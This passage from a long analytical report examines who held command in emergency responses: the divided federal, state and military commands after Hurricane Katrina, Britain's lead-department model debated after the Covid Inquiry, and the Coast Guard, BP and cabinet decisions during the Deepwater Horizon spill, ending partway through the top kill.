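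The department had some warning of the confusion. In April 2005 it ran a national exercise with a simulated plague in New Jersey and a simulated chemical attack in Connecticut, and participants were unsure what each of the two officials was meant to do. In a May report, the department acknowledged confusion "at all levels" about roles. The Senate committee found little sign that anyone had corrected the problem by August.

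### Separate commands in Louisiana

Colonel Jeff Smith, Louisiana's coordinating officer, told Congress that there were "literally three separate Federal commands". Lokey ran one with Smith in Baton Rouge, the state capital. Allen ran another from New Orleans after he replaced Brown in September, and Honoré ran the third from a ship docked in the city. Lokey and his deputy, Scott Wells, told the Select Committee that Brown had kept to a coordinating role, but that Allen began directing operations at once and exceeded his authority.

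Normally, a parish, as Louisiana calls its counties, sent a request for troops to Smith, who passed it to Lokey, who passed it to a military liaison. Honoré took requests directly from the parishes. Lokey praised him for "doing what had to be done to get things moving", even though Honoré was bypassing Lokey's office. The White House also credited Honoré's leadership with helping the military succeed. The Select Committee accepted that the normal process had broken down, but thought that Honoré's independence made it even harder for FEMA to hold the federal response together. Lokey also described the drawbacks, telling Senate investigators that people "were asking everybody for everything", which led to duplicated work and gaps.

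One such request slowed the evacuation of the Superdome, the stadium where more than ten thousand people had taken shelter. Phil Parr, who led FEMA's advance team in the city, worked through most of Tuesday night, 30 August, with a Louisiana National Guard officer on a plan to lift everyone out by helicopter, which they expected to take 30 hours. But Blanco had told the head of the state's Guard, Major General Bennett Landreneau, to ask Honoré for active-duty help. Early on Wednesday Landreneau told his officers at the stadium to stop planning because Honoré would take charge. FEMA knew nothing about the request. Parr said it caused people to get out 24 hours later than under his plan.

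At the Superdome, city police and Guard officers were in the same building from the start, unlike the services in Manchester, but they still had not agreed on a leader. Each later told investigators that the other had been in charge.

Blanco also rejected federal attempts to put the Guard and the active-duty troops under one command. Her consent mattered because most of the soldiers were not under federal command. According to the White House, about 3,000 active-duty troops were in the disaster area on 1 September, while nearly 22,000 Guard members had deployed to the region by the next day. The Select Committee blamed the division of command for delaying the active-duty troops.

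Separate commands did less harm to the rescues themselves. The Coast Guard and the National Guard each directed their own helicopters, and the Coast Guard officer in charge of air operations thought this divided the work well. Coast Guard teams rescued and evacuated more than 33,000 people. But the agencies had no shared plan for where to take the people they rescued, and some crews left them on raised highways in 98-degree heat, without food, water or transport. Crews could lift people off roofs without consulting another agency, but moving them on from the highways required someone else to know they were there and send buses.

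### Why unified command formed late

Smith and Lokey did not agree on joint objectives for Louisiana until 11 September, 13 days after landfall, and their first joint incident action plan followed three days later. These dates come from the homeland security department's inspector general and are stronger evidence than any later account of who was in charge.

The storm itself caused much of the delay. ICS assumes that local commanders run the scene and send requests upward, but flooding had forced New Orleans officials out of their emergency operations center. Carwile told the Senate committee that it is hard to "build from the bottom up if there is no bottom". The state's regular conference call with the parishes stopped on the day of landfall and did not resume for 11 days.

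Louisiana was also short of people who knew the system. Its emergency office had fewer than 50 staff, and a few days after landfall the state brought in consultants to teach them and Guard members the basics of ICS. FEMA normally opens a joint field office, where federal and state officials work together, within three days, but took 12 after Katrina. Until it opened, Lokey held many staff meetings in hallways.

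The Senate committee mostly blamed the state's lack of training, relying heavily on Lokey and Wells, who had reason to prefer that explanation. Smith insisted that everyone in the state's operations center had known who was in charge. The Select Committee found recordings of the center's calls from before landfall orderly, but it had none from the first days afterward, when the dispute mattered most. It blamed every level of government and especially criticized Chertoff for making decisions late. The White House instead emphasized that federal plans relied on state and local governments to direct the help, and called Louisiana's government "incapacitated". That description fits New Orleans but is too strong for the state government, whose command facilities the Select Committee found generally intact.

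In Mississippi, Carwile and Robert Latham, the head of the state's emergency agency, believed they had a working unified command after two or three days of chaos. They had planned together before the storm, and Latham said neither made a decision without the other knowing. Carwile had also sent a FEMA employee to each of three local operations centers on the coast. State and local responders had extensive ICS training.

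The two men were judging their own work. Mississippi did not have the same kind of flood after the storm, but its coast was devastated and it lost most of its ordinary telephone service. Mississippi worked under the same National Response Plan as Louisiana, so the plan's defects alone cannot explain Louisiana's delay. *Unified Command and the State-Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina in Mississippi* describes officials using the same approach during Florida's hurricanes in 2004, before the plan existed.

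### What changed when Allen took over

Allen arrived with the same title as Brown but without Brown's power over the coordinating officers. He gave instructions anyway, and later complained that agencies that disliked an instruction went to their headquarters in Washington to get it reversed.

The government eventually made Allen the Federal Coordinating Officer for Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama as well. According to the Select Committee, it did so almost two weeks after he replaced Brown, once the department recognized that he could not legally spend federal money or direct federal agencies. The Senate committee puts the change at about three weeks. The government settled who led the federal response by giving the lead official the older post, which carried the legal powers that the new post lacked.

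The governors still commanded their Guard troops after the change. The change also can't explain Louisiana's first joint plan, because Smith and Lokey had already produced it.

The change had a drawback for Mississippi, where Carwile had been half of a unified command that worked. He and the other two coordinating officers became deputies. Carwile believed that a coordinating officer should work beside state officials every day, and said that Allen had until then paid no attention to Mississippi. The Select Committee reported that the confusion prompted Carwile, one of FEMA's most respected coordinating officers, to resign. A separate lead official for Louisiana would have avoided this, but then nobody below Washington could have moved federal resources between the three states.

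A title that carries little authority is also unfair to the person who holds it. Domestic Preparedness, a trade publication, notes that the public generally assumed the Principal Federal Official was in charge and therefore accountable for the outcome.

### Britain's lead departments

Britain assigns each major type of emergency to a lead government department, which plans for it and leads the response and recovery. This is usually the department that handles the subject in normal times. For a pandemic in England, it was the Department of Health and Social Care.

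In a pandemic, ministers may soon have to close schools, control borders and pay people to stay at home, and the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) is responsible for none of these. Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, said "too much was asked of DHSC" early on, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Heather Hallett, published its first report on 18 July 2024. It concluded that the model was fundamentally unsuited to preparing for "whole-system" emergencies, which involve every part of government. It reasoned that a single department had little ability to coordinate or direct policy across the others, according to NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 report* (2024). The Inquiry recommended abolishing the model for such emergencies and having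 the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of government, lead instead.

The recommendation covered only preparedness and resilience for whole-system emergencies, so a department could still lead on a problem within its own field. The Cabinet Office would monitor other departments' preparations, help them correct problems and escalate what they failed to fix. These powers would not include giving orders, so the Cabinet Office would still need senior ministers to overrule a department that refused to change a bad plan.

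Ministers replied on 16 January 2025 that they broadly agreed with Hallett and would address all her recommendations. But they refused to abolish the lead department model, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. In an update that July, the UK government (2025) argued that stronger central leadership should "bolster" the lead departments. It said these departments had the expertise, tools and relationships with their sectors, and that copying their work at the center would leave people unsure whom to deal with.

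Hallett had already objected in a letter to the responsible minister, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025). She repeated that only the Cabinet Office could oversee the whole of government, and asked for specific action to strengthen it. The Cabinet Office promised in its *CDL letter to Baroness Hallett* (2025) that a review of resilience would address its role.

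The UK still has lead departments in 2026, with a stronger role for the center of government. In its response to the Inquiry's second report, the government said that the Cabinet Office had worked with other departments on plans for particular whole-system emergencies, including pandemics. These plans define roles, structures and how decisions are made. The government also wrote new guidance for lead departments in 2025, which suggests that it intended to keep them.

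Hallett's argument is stronger than the government's when it comes to pandemics. The government's case supports having the health department plan for hospitals, but expertise in hospitals doesn't give its officials authority over the departments that run schools or borders. The new plans could solve this problem if they specify who decides when two departments disagree.

### When a lead agency is enough

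Some leads can direct other agencies, as a Federal Coordinating Officer could direct federal agencies in one state. Others can only coordinate, so the agencies are free to refuse their requests. The weakest can only report problems to a superior and depend on that person to act. On paper, the Principal Federal Official was a coordinator who also reported to Chertoff, but Allen acted as though he could direct the agencies, and the public believed he could.

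Coordination is often enough when an emergency stays within one sector. If a disease spreads only among cattle, the agriculture department already knows the vets, farmers' organizations and laboratories, and probably has most of the legal powers it needs. It rarely has to ask another department for anything difficult, and Parliament and the public know whom to hold responsible. A central office that took over would have to learn the subject and meet the people while the disease spread.

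The difficulty comes when an emergency spreads beyond its sector, because someone has to notice and change which agency leads. The US plan of 2005 included a Catastrophic Incident Annex, under which federal agencies would send help in exceptional disasters without waiting for states to ask. Chertoff never invoked it. Officials later argued that it covered only disasters that came without warning, but it contained no such limit.

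Even the plan's simplest trigger caused confusion. On 30 August Chertoff declared Katrina an "Incident of National Significance", which the White House described as the first formal declaration of its kind. The Select Committee thought he should have done so by 27 August, two days before landfall. But the Senate committee pointed out that, under the plan, Katrina had already become such an incident when the president declared an emergency on the 27th, and Chertoff admitted that his own declaration was unnecessary.

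The White House wanted the homeland security and defense departments to plan for extraordinary disasters in which the military would lead the federal response. The Select Committee also wanted federal help to start sooner, but stressed that this did not require taking over the states' authority. David Heyman, a security analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House Reports Lessons From Katrina*, objected that nobody had said what conditions would put the military in charge instead of Homeland Security.

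## Deepwater Horizon: who commanded the oil spill response

Federal law is much clearer about who leads after an oil spill than after a hurricane. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, six contingency plans applied to the spill. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required the president to expand the National Contingency Plan, the federal regulations for spills of oil and hazardous substances. Amendments to the plan in 1994 strengthened the role of the Federal On-Scene Coordinator, who in coastal waters is usually the Coast Guard officer responsible for the nearest port.

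On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and the rig sank two days later. Oil flowed from BP's Macondo well, about a mile below the surface, until 15 July. The government estimated the total at 4.9 million barrels.

### The polluter pays and the coordinator directs

The responsible party for an offshore well is the company that holds the lease or permit. It is liable for damage from the spill and for the cost of removing the oil. It is also part of the unified command, along with the federal and state coordinators. The plan requires the company to clean up the spill from the start, and the federal coordinator may let it do the work under supervision.

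The Federal On-Scene Coordinator still has the final say. If a spill substantially threatens public health or welfare, the coordinator "must direct all response efforts", according to the regulation quoted in *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a draft staff paper from the National Oil Spill Commission, which investigated the disaster. The three fire chiefs in the Pasadena exercise had no such rule to settle their dispute over the air tankers.

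Congress had practical reasons for giving the polluter such a large part. An oil company knows its own equipment, and the government avoids a lawsuit if the company pays during the cleanup. The law also leaves most cleanup equipment to private companies. The Coast Guard checks that companies have planned for spills and paid for enough boats and crews. In a major spill, it decides how to use these resources.

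The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund can cover costs that the responsible party does not pay directly. States cannot spend from the fund without the coordinator's authorization, which gives the coordinator some control over what they do. By 19 September 2010, the fund had paid out more than $580 million and BP had reportedly spent over $9.5 billion, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010), by Admiral Thad Allen. The fund could spend no more than $1 billion on any one incident. If BP had refused or been unable to pay, the government would have needed a new law to keep the response going.

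The company's interests and the public's can also conflict. BP and the public both wanted the well closed quickly, but the civil penalty was $1,000 for every barrel spilled, or $3,000 for gross negligence, so BP stood to gain from a low estimate of the spill. The Commission's staff also pointed out that a company might want to use more dispersant, a chemical that breaks oil into small droplets, than is good for the sea. Oil spread thinly through deep water is harder to document than oil on a beach.

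### From the command posts to Washington

The Coast Guard built the response in three levels.

| Level | Who led it | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Incident command posts in Houma (Louisiana), Mobile (Alabama), Miami and Houston | Coast Guard officers working with BP staff. Captain Joseph Paradis led the Houma post until Captain Edwin Stanton formally took over on 28 May. | Most tactical decisions |
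| Unified Area Command in Robert, Louisiana, and later New Orleans | The Federal On-Scene Coordinator: Rear Admiral Mary Landry, then Rear Admiral James Watson from 1 June, and later Paul Zukunft. The states and BP also had seats. | Sharing out resources, dealing with BP and settling conflicts |
| National Incident Command in Washington | Admiral Thad Allen, from 30 April | National coordination, politics and the press |

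Paradis was the first Federal On-Scene Coordinator because his unit was already fighting the fire and searching for survivors. Landry took over when the response became too large for one port.

Allen, who had led the federal response to Katrina in its later stages, was the first person to serve as National Incident Commander. The post exists only after the government declares a Spill of National Significance, which it did for the first time on 29 April. The regulation lets the commander take over the coordinator's job of communicating with the public and managing resources nationally, but it adds almost nothing else, so Allen had to work out the rest of the role himself. He thought of his office as a relief valve that would keep political pressure away from the people working on the spill.

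Allen's power to direct BP came from the Clean Water Act, not from his title. The act gives that power to the president, and presidents have delegated it down to the head of the Coast Guard and the on-scene coordinators. Allen had it at first because he was head of the Coast Guard. He would have lost it when he left that job on 25 May, but Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, delegated the main part to him personally. He could therefore give binding orders, which he could not do in his first weeks on Katrina, and he issued 17 directives to BP aimed at stopping the flow.

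The government took ten days to appoint Allen, partly because responders expected BP to control the well quickly. One senior Coast Guard official doubted that the oil would reach land and hesitated to open more command posts. Responders worked from BP's estimate of 1,000 barrels a day until 28 April, when government scientists raised it to 5,000. The government set up the national command within two days of that change. The final estimate averages about 56,000 barrels a day over 87 days. Coast Guard officers insisted that they had always prepared for the worst case and would have done nothing differently. Their claim is hard to believe for the early days, because they also told the Commission's staff that they had been too optimistic.

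By 15 July, when the well stopped flowing, the response involved about 44,000 people and more than 6,870 vessels in five states. Some of that growth was for show. In late May President Obama promised to triple the federal effort, although most responders thought they had enough equipment. The Coast Guard tracked progress in a regular report called "Status on Tripling", and Allen's staff felt obliged to buy every skimmer they could find.

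### Boom along the whole coast

Boom is a floating barrier. At sea it gathers oil so that crews can skim it off or burn it, and absorbent boom soaks up oil along beaches and marshes. The coordinator had authority over where boom went. But the marshes change shape so often that the area contingency plan had no map of where to put it, so its placement was open to dispute along every stretch of coast.

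People waiting for oil to arrive could see boom but not the skimmers far offshore. Every state and parish wanted its whole shoreline protected. Billy Nungesser, president of Louisiana's Plaquemines Parish, was complaining about shortages within ten days of the explosion. In May Governor Bobby Jindal said that Louisiana had asked for 5 million feet of hard boom and received 786,185, while another 143,000 feet sat idle. His complaint about the idle boom may have been reasonable, but his request was impossible to meet, because even two months later the whole five-state response had only about 4.12 million feet. When the Coast Guard moved boom to Louisiana, where the danger was greatest, Alabama's governor complained that his own coast was exposed.

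The coordinator's legal authority never changed, but political pressure increasingly determined where crews placed boom. Responders were told from above to "keep the parishes happy". Crews put what one responder called "political boom" in channels where strong tides made it useless and on shores that the oil was unlikely to reach. In bad weather, boom could also blow into the marshes and damage the grass it was meant to protect, so crews removed it before storms and put it back afterward.

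BP made the coordinator's job harder by giving money directly to state and local governments. On 5 May it gave $25 million each to Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama and Florida to speed up their plans, and it later gave smaller sums to individual parishes. None of this money needed the coordinator's approval. Some states and parishes used it to buy their own boom, which left less boom for the unified command to send where the oil was heading.

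The argument lasted at least until late July, when the Coast Guard began removing boom ahead of a storm. Nungesser threatened to slash the tires of the trucks carrying it away, though he later said he had been joking. Other parish presidents ordered that no equipment leave their parishes, and Coast Guard responders said they were threatened with arrest if they moved any. The dispute was never settled, and oil washed up on beaches despite the miles of boom.

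Most of the evidence that the extra boom was wasteful comes from Coast Guard officers, who had reason to defend their choices. Local people gave other investigators a different account. The House Oversight Committee's *BP Oil Spill Recovery Effort* (2012), written by Republican congressman Darrell Issa's staff, drew on interviews with more than 50 officials and more than 50 residents. It said the administration's account directly contradicted what federal and local officials had experienced on the ground. The report was partisan, but the local complaint about being ignored had some basis. The Coast Guard waited until late May to assign more senior liaison officers to parishes and coastal counties, and relations improved after it did.

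### Louisiana's sand berms

On 8 May Jindal and Nungesser proposed dredging sand to build long, low barriers, called berms, in front of Louisiana's barrier islands. Oil is easier to remove from sand than from a marsh. The state's original plan needed more than 92 million cubic yards of material and would have taken six to nine months.

The berms required two federal decisions. The Army Corps of Engineers decided whether to grant the dredging permit, and Allen decided whether the berms would be part of the spill response, which determined whether BP or the trust fund could be made to pay for them.

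Louisiana applied to the Corps for a permit to build berms on 11 May and revised its application three days later. The Corps hesitated because it feared that even temporary berms would disrupt the tides. Nungesser said on national news that he could already have built ten miles. On 27 May, the Corps offered a permit for 45 of the 128 miles the state wanted, according to ENR's *Louisiana Gets Emergency Permits For 45 Miles Of Berms*. Stokstad (2010) reported the next day, in *Sand Berm Approved to Fight Oil; Scientists Skeptical*, that scientists doubted the berms would last or stop much oil.

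Allen at first approved a single section of three to five miles. Making it part of the federal response allowed BP or the trust fund to pay for it and would let officials study how well it worked, according to Maritime Professional's *Adm. Allen Approves Section of Louisiana Barrier Island Project* (2010). Allen's working group had advised against building in all the areas that the Corps had permitted. The group thought such a large construction project during an active spill would be neither prudent nor effective, according to a government statement carried by eNewsPF.

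This was a sensible compromise, since one section would have shown whether the idea worked before anyone paid for the rest. But the trial hardly had time to begin before Allen approved a larger part of the plan on 2 June, according to the political blog Crooks and Liars (2010). That was less than a week after his first decision and 22 days after the state had applied. The federal government halted the dredging on 22 June, then let it resume a week later at a site farther away.

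According to ENR's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Study Slams Gov. Jindal's Berms*, the Commission concluded in December 2010 that the berms cost $360 million and blocked only about 1,000 barrels of oil. That is about $360,000 a barrel. Burning, skimming and dispersants together removed or dispersed between 890,000 and 1.85 million barrels. Contractors were still building berms five months after the well stopped flowing.

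The Commission attributed the approval largely to political pressure from Louisiana's elected officials and from Obama, according to SEJ's *Louisiana Berms Ineffective in Capturing Oil From BP Spill*. Jindal dismissed the report as partisan, according to the blog Little Green Footballs' *Jindal sand berm project was a colossal waste of time and money*. The Commission accepted that the berms may have been of some use in restoring the coast. That could justify spending state money on them, but it was a poor reason to treat them as an emergency measure against oil.

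Allen had the authority to refuse. In the boom dispute, too, federal officers had the legal power but gave way. A rule that names one decision-maker can settle a disagreement within a unified command, but it doesn't protect that person from pressure when a governor and a president want the same decision.

### Who decided on dispersants

The dispute over dispersants took place mostly within the federal government. The contingency plan assigns decisions about dispersants to a Regional Response Team of federal agencies and states. Each region had already weighed the harm dispersants do in open water against the harm oil does on shore, and had written guidelines on when to use them. The Gulf team had approved surface spraying in advance, so in the first days Paradis could order it without asking anyone.

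BP also wanted to release dispersant at the leaking well, 5,000 feet down, a use nobody had planned for. Coast Guard officials asked the Regional Response Team, which allowed tests.

As press attention to dispersants grew, Lisa Jackson, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), took over decisions about them. She bypassed the regional team and limited dispersant use through directives to BP that Coast Guard officials co-signed. The directives covered use on the surface as well as at the seabed, so they displaced guidelines the region had already approved. Many responders considered surface dispersant one of their best tools for protecting the coast, and they could not see why political appointees who had not helped make the plans were now replacing them.

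The oil industry also valued dispersants. *Oil Spill Preparedness and Response* (2010), by a joint industry task force (JITF), recommended treating oil as close to the source as possible, starting under water, to keep it away from sensitive shores. That may be good advice, but oil companies also benefit when damage is hard to see.

Allen argued in his report that the government should have asked the regional team, or a larger group of agencies if the task was too big, to compare the risks of dispersants with those of oil on the shoreline in this spill. "We did not do that," he wrote. The National Oil Spill Commission's staff were more ambivalent about having agency heads decide. They thought it may have made the decisions more transparent and the decision-makers more accountable, but had also exposed the decisions to political criticism and delay. The arrangement left both the public and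 the responders unsure who was in charge.

Jackson had a good case when it came to using dispersant at the seabed, because nobody knew what large amounts would do at that depth and the regional team's planning did not cover it. Her case was weaker for dispersant used on the surface, where the government had spent years preparing for the decision. Even there, the regional planners had not expected a new spill every day for three months, and they might have changed their guidelines if anyone had asked them.

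Much the same happened to the National Response Team. Allen had asked it to meet on the day the rig sank, expecting it to advise him. But cabinet members joined its first conference call in place of the usual officials, and Napolitano chaired. The team was soon spending its time preparing briefings for the cabinet members. Allen's staff had to create a new body, the Interagency Solutions Group, to do the team's original job. More than 20 agencies sent people to the group, which worked on problems ranging from estimating the flow of oil to testing seafood.

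### Was BP in command?

Many people thought, with good evidence, that BP was running the response. The Houston command post was in BP's offices. BP staff held positions throughout the response organization, and in some cases Coast Guard members reported to them. Most of the workers on the beaches were contractors paid by BP. In the early weeks, the company and the government held joint press conferences.

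The law intends most of this. The polluter has to pay, take part and supply crews, and the government keeps little equipment of its own. Under ICS, a Coast Guard member could take assignments from a BP manager, just as a Pasadena crew could take them from a Forest Service operations chief. BP's managers in turn worked under objectives that the federal coordinator could change.

The charge that BP, rather than the government, ran the response was strongest at the well. BP operated the underwater robots and controlled the ships above them, and some Coast Guard officers said that at first they had mostly watched. BP had good reason to limit traffic over the well, because some of the ships there had to hold their position to within a few feet. But scientists who wanted to measure the flow needed BP's cooperation to get near it, and the size of BP's penalty depended on their results. The government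 was legally in command of work that it could not do itself or fully check, and this became a more serious problem as BP's attempts to close the well failed.

The government also made its position harder to understand. At a press conference on 29 April, Coast Guard admiral Sally Brice-O'Hara called BP "our partner". Napolitano immediately corrected her, saying "They are not our partner!" Both were describing the law, under which BP was a member of the unified command and would also be liable for the damage. Around the end of May the joint press conferences stopped, and Allen began to brief the press alone.

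The U.S. Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review* (2011) found that BP and Coast Guard staff had worked well together, with "absolutely no evidence" of collusion. This conclusion deserves some caution because the head of the Coast Guard commissioned the review, two retired Coast Guard admirals led it, and the oil industry supplied some of its advisers. But the team also had members from other federal agencies and four states, and it harshly criticized the Coast Guard's planning.

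To reduce the distrust, Allen had suggested having an independent person with no duty to BP's shareholders represent the company and approve its spending. He withdrew the idea in his own report because people had mistaken it for a proposal to change the plan, and he believed the existing rules would work if officials understood them. The Commission's staff proposed a more modest change, closer government oversight on questions where the polluter's interests differ from the public's. The company could then still run its ships and robots while government scientists measured the flow. The staff's proposal seems better, because an independent representative would still have depended on BP's engineers for information about the well.

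### The model that the states expected

State and local officials on the Gulf coast knew the Stafford Act much better than the rules for oil spills. Under that act, the governor leads the response to a hurricane and asks for federal help, as the governors of Louisiana and Mississippi did in 2005. In an oil spill, the federal coordinator leads and the state is part of the unified command. Jindal's advisers reportedly spent days working out which law applied. Federal responders felt that the states were telling them to "give us the money and go away".

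Under the plan, each state is supposed to send an official who knows about oil spills. Louisiana sent Roland Guidry, its designated coordinator, but after about 11 days Jindal removed him and took the position himself. Nobody else could then speak for the state in the unified command, so decisions had to wait for the governor's office. The governors of the other four states also took over the role at some point, though the conflicts were worst in Louisiana.

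The states had signed the area contingency plans, but their leaders often did not know what was in them. When a Coast Guard officer showed one official his own signature on a plan, the official replied, "I didn't sign that." The officer took him to mean that nobody had explained the plan to him. The Coast Guard's commander at Morgan City, Louisiana, said he had regularly invited parish representatives to planning meetings but that few came. The parishes said nobody had invited them to spill exercises, although they took part in hurricane drills every year.

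Better exercises might have prevented some of this. Local leaders and cabinet-level officials, two of the groups that would cause the most trouble for the plan, had never practiced using it. In 2002 Allen took part in a New Orleans exercise that simulated a well blowout about 80 miles from the Macondo site. State officials participated, but no mayors or parish presidents did. Cabinet-level officials did not take part in another national spill exercise in March 2010, a month before the explosion.

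Allen described the result as the "political and social nullification" of the contingency plan. He said this happened because the public refused to accept BP's role and some state and local officials were unwilling to accept federal direction. He still thought the plan was sound and that its basic structure should stay. The Commission's staff thought the plan had worked in some respects but had been inadequate for a spill of this size, and they wanted separate procedures for the largest spills.

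Many of the people interviewed for the Coast Guard's review said ICS had worked as intended, because responders could expand and adapt the organization as the spill grew. The review was much more critical of the area plans in the Gulf. Some sections still read "To Be Developed" after more than a decade of work, and some plans had no worst-case scenario for the offshore wells in their own area. The review team thought the plans might have been inadequate even for smaller spills. It also warned that state and local politicians would keep affecting operations until the Coast Guard brought them into the planning.

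Plans for Alaska and San Francisco already gave local officials a role by providing for a Local On-Scene Coordinator. San Francisco had added the position after the ship Cosco Busan spilled oil in its bay in 2007. The Commission's staff suggested the same for the Gulf, though they recognized that its long coast has far more communities to represent. A parish president with a seat in the command might still have demanded too much boom, but would have had to argue for it in front of officials from neighboring parishes who wanted the same boom.

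Allen also wanted future National Incident Commanders to hold the Clean Water Act powers without needing a secretary to delegate them. And he wanted the government to decide what happens when a hurricane drives spilled oil ashore. In that case, the state would be in charge of the disaster under the Stafford Act, while the coordinator would be in charge of the oil under the contingency plan. Nobody had settled who would clear oily debris or pay for it.

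In 2021 the EPA amended the contingency plan's dispersant rules so that a responsible party must monitor the water whenever it uses dispersant below the surface, or on the surface for more than 96 hours. The monitoring gives officials better information for deciding on dispersant use, but the amendment does not prevent an agency head from taking that decision away from the regional team again.

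## Deepwater Horizon: how government and BP decided to stop the well

BP had the data and most of the people who understood the well, and for weeks federal officials approved operations they could barely judge. *Stopping the Spill* (2010), a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, follows the decisions from the explosion on 20 April to the final sealing of the well on 19 September. It relies heavily on interviews with people who had their own decisions to defend.

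BP proposed all the main operations. Over the summer, more people reviewed its plans, and more senior officials had to approve them.

| Operation | Who proposed it | Who reviewed it | Who could veto it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the valves on the well, from 21 April | BP and Transocean, the rig's owner | Federal regulators, who described themselves as observers | Nobody outside the companies had to approve the first attempts |
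| Relief wells, from 2 May | BP, though the interior secretary insisted on a second one as a backup | The federal drilling regulator | The regulator, through its permits |
| Containment dome, 6–7 May | BP | The regulator and the Coast Guard, for safety | The coordinator |
| Top kill, 26–28 May | BP | The same agencies, with some modeling by government scientists | The coordinator, and Energy Secretary Steven Chu once it had begun |
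| Capping stack, installed 10–12 July | BP | Chu's advisers, the national laboratories and cabinet members | President Obama and Admiral Allen |
| Closing the capping stack, 15 July | BP, under limits agreed with government scientists | Chu's advisers, Exxon, Shell and outside experts | Allen |
| Static kill, 3–5 August | BP | Chu's advisers and industry experts | Allen and the government's team |

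### Approval without much review

The blowout preventer, a 53-foot stack of valves on the seabed, should have sealed the well. BP and Transocean spent two weeks trying to close it with robots. For nearly ten days, engineers trying to close one valve used a control panel that operated a different valve, meant only for tests. Transocean had changed the plumbing without properly recording the change, so a government engineer who checked the plans might well have missed the mistake too.

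The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, was the only federal agency responsible for understanding deepwater wells. Its officials in Houston helped BP identify hazards in each written procedure. They and the Coast Guard then approved the procedure, a senior MMS official in Louisiana reviewed it again, and the coordinator gave the final go-ahead. But MMS did not try to judge whether an operation was likely to work, or to suggest alternatives.

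MMS never had more than five people in Houston for this work. One of them worked over 80 hours a week and still missed more than half of the BP engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. When senior Interior Department officials asked two MMS employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company.

The containment dome showed what this kind of approval could miss. BP wanted to lower a 98-ton steel box over the larger leak and pipe the oil to a ship. Gas from the well could combine with cold seawater to form hydrates, an icy slush that would clog the box. BP planned to prevent this with warm water once the dome was in place, but it had no plan for hydrates that formed on the way down. Those hydrates blocked the opening and made the dome so buoyant that it began to float toward the ships above.

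BP had told the Interior Department's leaders that the dome's chance of success was "Medium/High". BP's chief operating officer for exploration and production, Doug Suttles, later told the Commission's staff that the company's engineers had put it at 50 percent at best. Outside experts said the industry had widely expected the dome to fail. Nobody in government had examined BP's plan for dealing with hydrates closely enough to tell which view was right.

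### Chu's team arrives

In early May, scientists from three of the Energy Department's national laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, began helping BP assess the well's condition. The interior secretary, Ken Salazar, asked Marcia McNutt, the head of the US Geological Survey, to stay in Houston and oversee the work. On 10 May Obama told Chu, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, to form a team. On 11 May Chu phoned several prominent scientists and asked them to join him at a meeting with BP at 6:30 the next morning.

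Chu's advisers included a former head of petroleum engineering at Berkeley and Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb and had worked on putting out oil fires in Kuwait. Others had no experience with oil and gas. They spent much of May learning the subject, while BP continued to set the strategy.

Neither Chu's advisers nor the laboratories had a formal place in the unified command. The laboratory staff worked on the 18th floor of BP's headquarters, while McNutt, MMS and the Coast Guard worked on the third. One MMS official who was there until early July never dealt with the laboratory team and did not know what it was working on. BP supplied data when officials asked for it but did not volunteer it, so officials had to know what to ask for. The scientists had no process for sending BP formal requests until mid-June.

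Allen's report, published by the U.S. Coast Guard, cites Chu's team as an example of how the government ensured adequate oversight. That is fair for July but not for early May, since the Commission's staff concluded that effective oversight began only in late May.

### Low estimates of the flow

According to The Maritime Executive's *Measuring the Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, responders had said that accurate estimates of the flow were not important to their operations. The National Incident Command nevertheless set up a Flow Rate Technical Group on 19 May, and McNutt began leading it four days later. By then, BP and the government had used figures that were far too low.

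| Date | Estimated barrels a day | How people used the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Until 28 April | 1,000 | Early planning for the spill |
| 28 April to 27 May | 5,000, the official figure | The national laboratories modeled the top kill with it |
| Early May | No more than 13,000 to 14,000, BP's internal view according to Suttles | BP planned to connect the dome to a ship that could process 15,000 |
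| 27 May | At least 12,000 to 25,000 | It came out the day after the top kill began |
| Mid-July | 55,000 | A government scientist used it to check whether the closed well was leaking |
| August | 53,000 to 62,000 | It produced the total of 4.9 million barrels |

The Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* gives the August estimate an uncertainty of about 10 percent either way. A team led by the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution estimated a similar flow of about 57,000 barrels a day (WHOI, 2011). BP, whose penalty depended on the total spilled, suggested that the government's figure was 20 to 50 percent too high.

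BP had publicly predicted that the dome would capture about 85 percent of the oil. BP's collection ship could have handled only about a quarter of the actual flow, even without hydrates. BP executives said no other collection ship was available, so a better estimate of the flow might not have changed the attempt. The dome also posed little risk to the well.

### The top kill

A top kill forces heavy drilling mud into the top of a well fast enough to push the oil back down. Paul Tooms, BP's vice president of engineering, told the Commission's staff that the top kill was unlikely to work at the planned pumping rates if more than 15,000 barrels a day were flowing. On 26 May, the day the operation began, a BP engineer told a senior federal official that the limit was 13,000. The official replied that a new government estimate would put the flow at no less than 12,000 to 25,000. The engineer thought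 there might be some margin above his limit, and the operation went ahead.

BP pumped mud into the well at up to 53 barrels a minute on the first day and 80 (about 115,000 a day) on the third. Scientific American's *How Science Stopped BP's Gulf of Mexico Oil Spill* explains that a flow from the well above 50,000 barrels a day had enough pressure to blow the mud back out.

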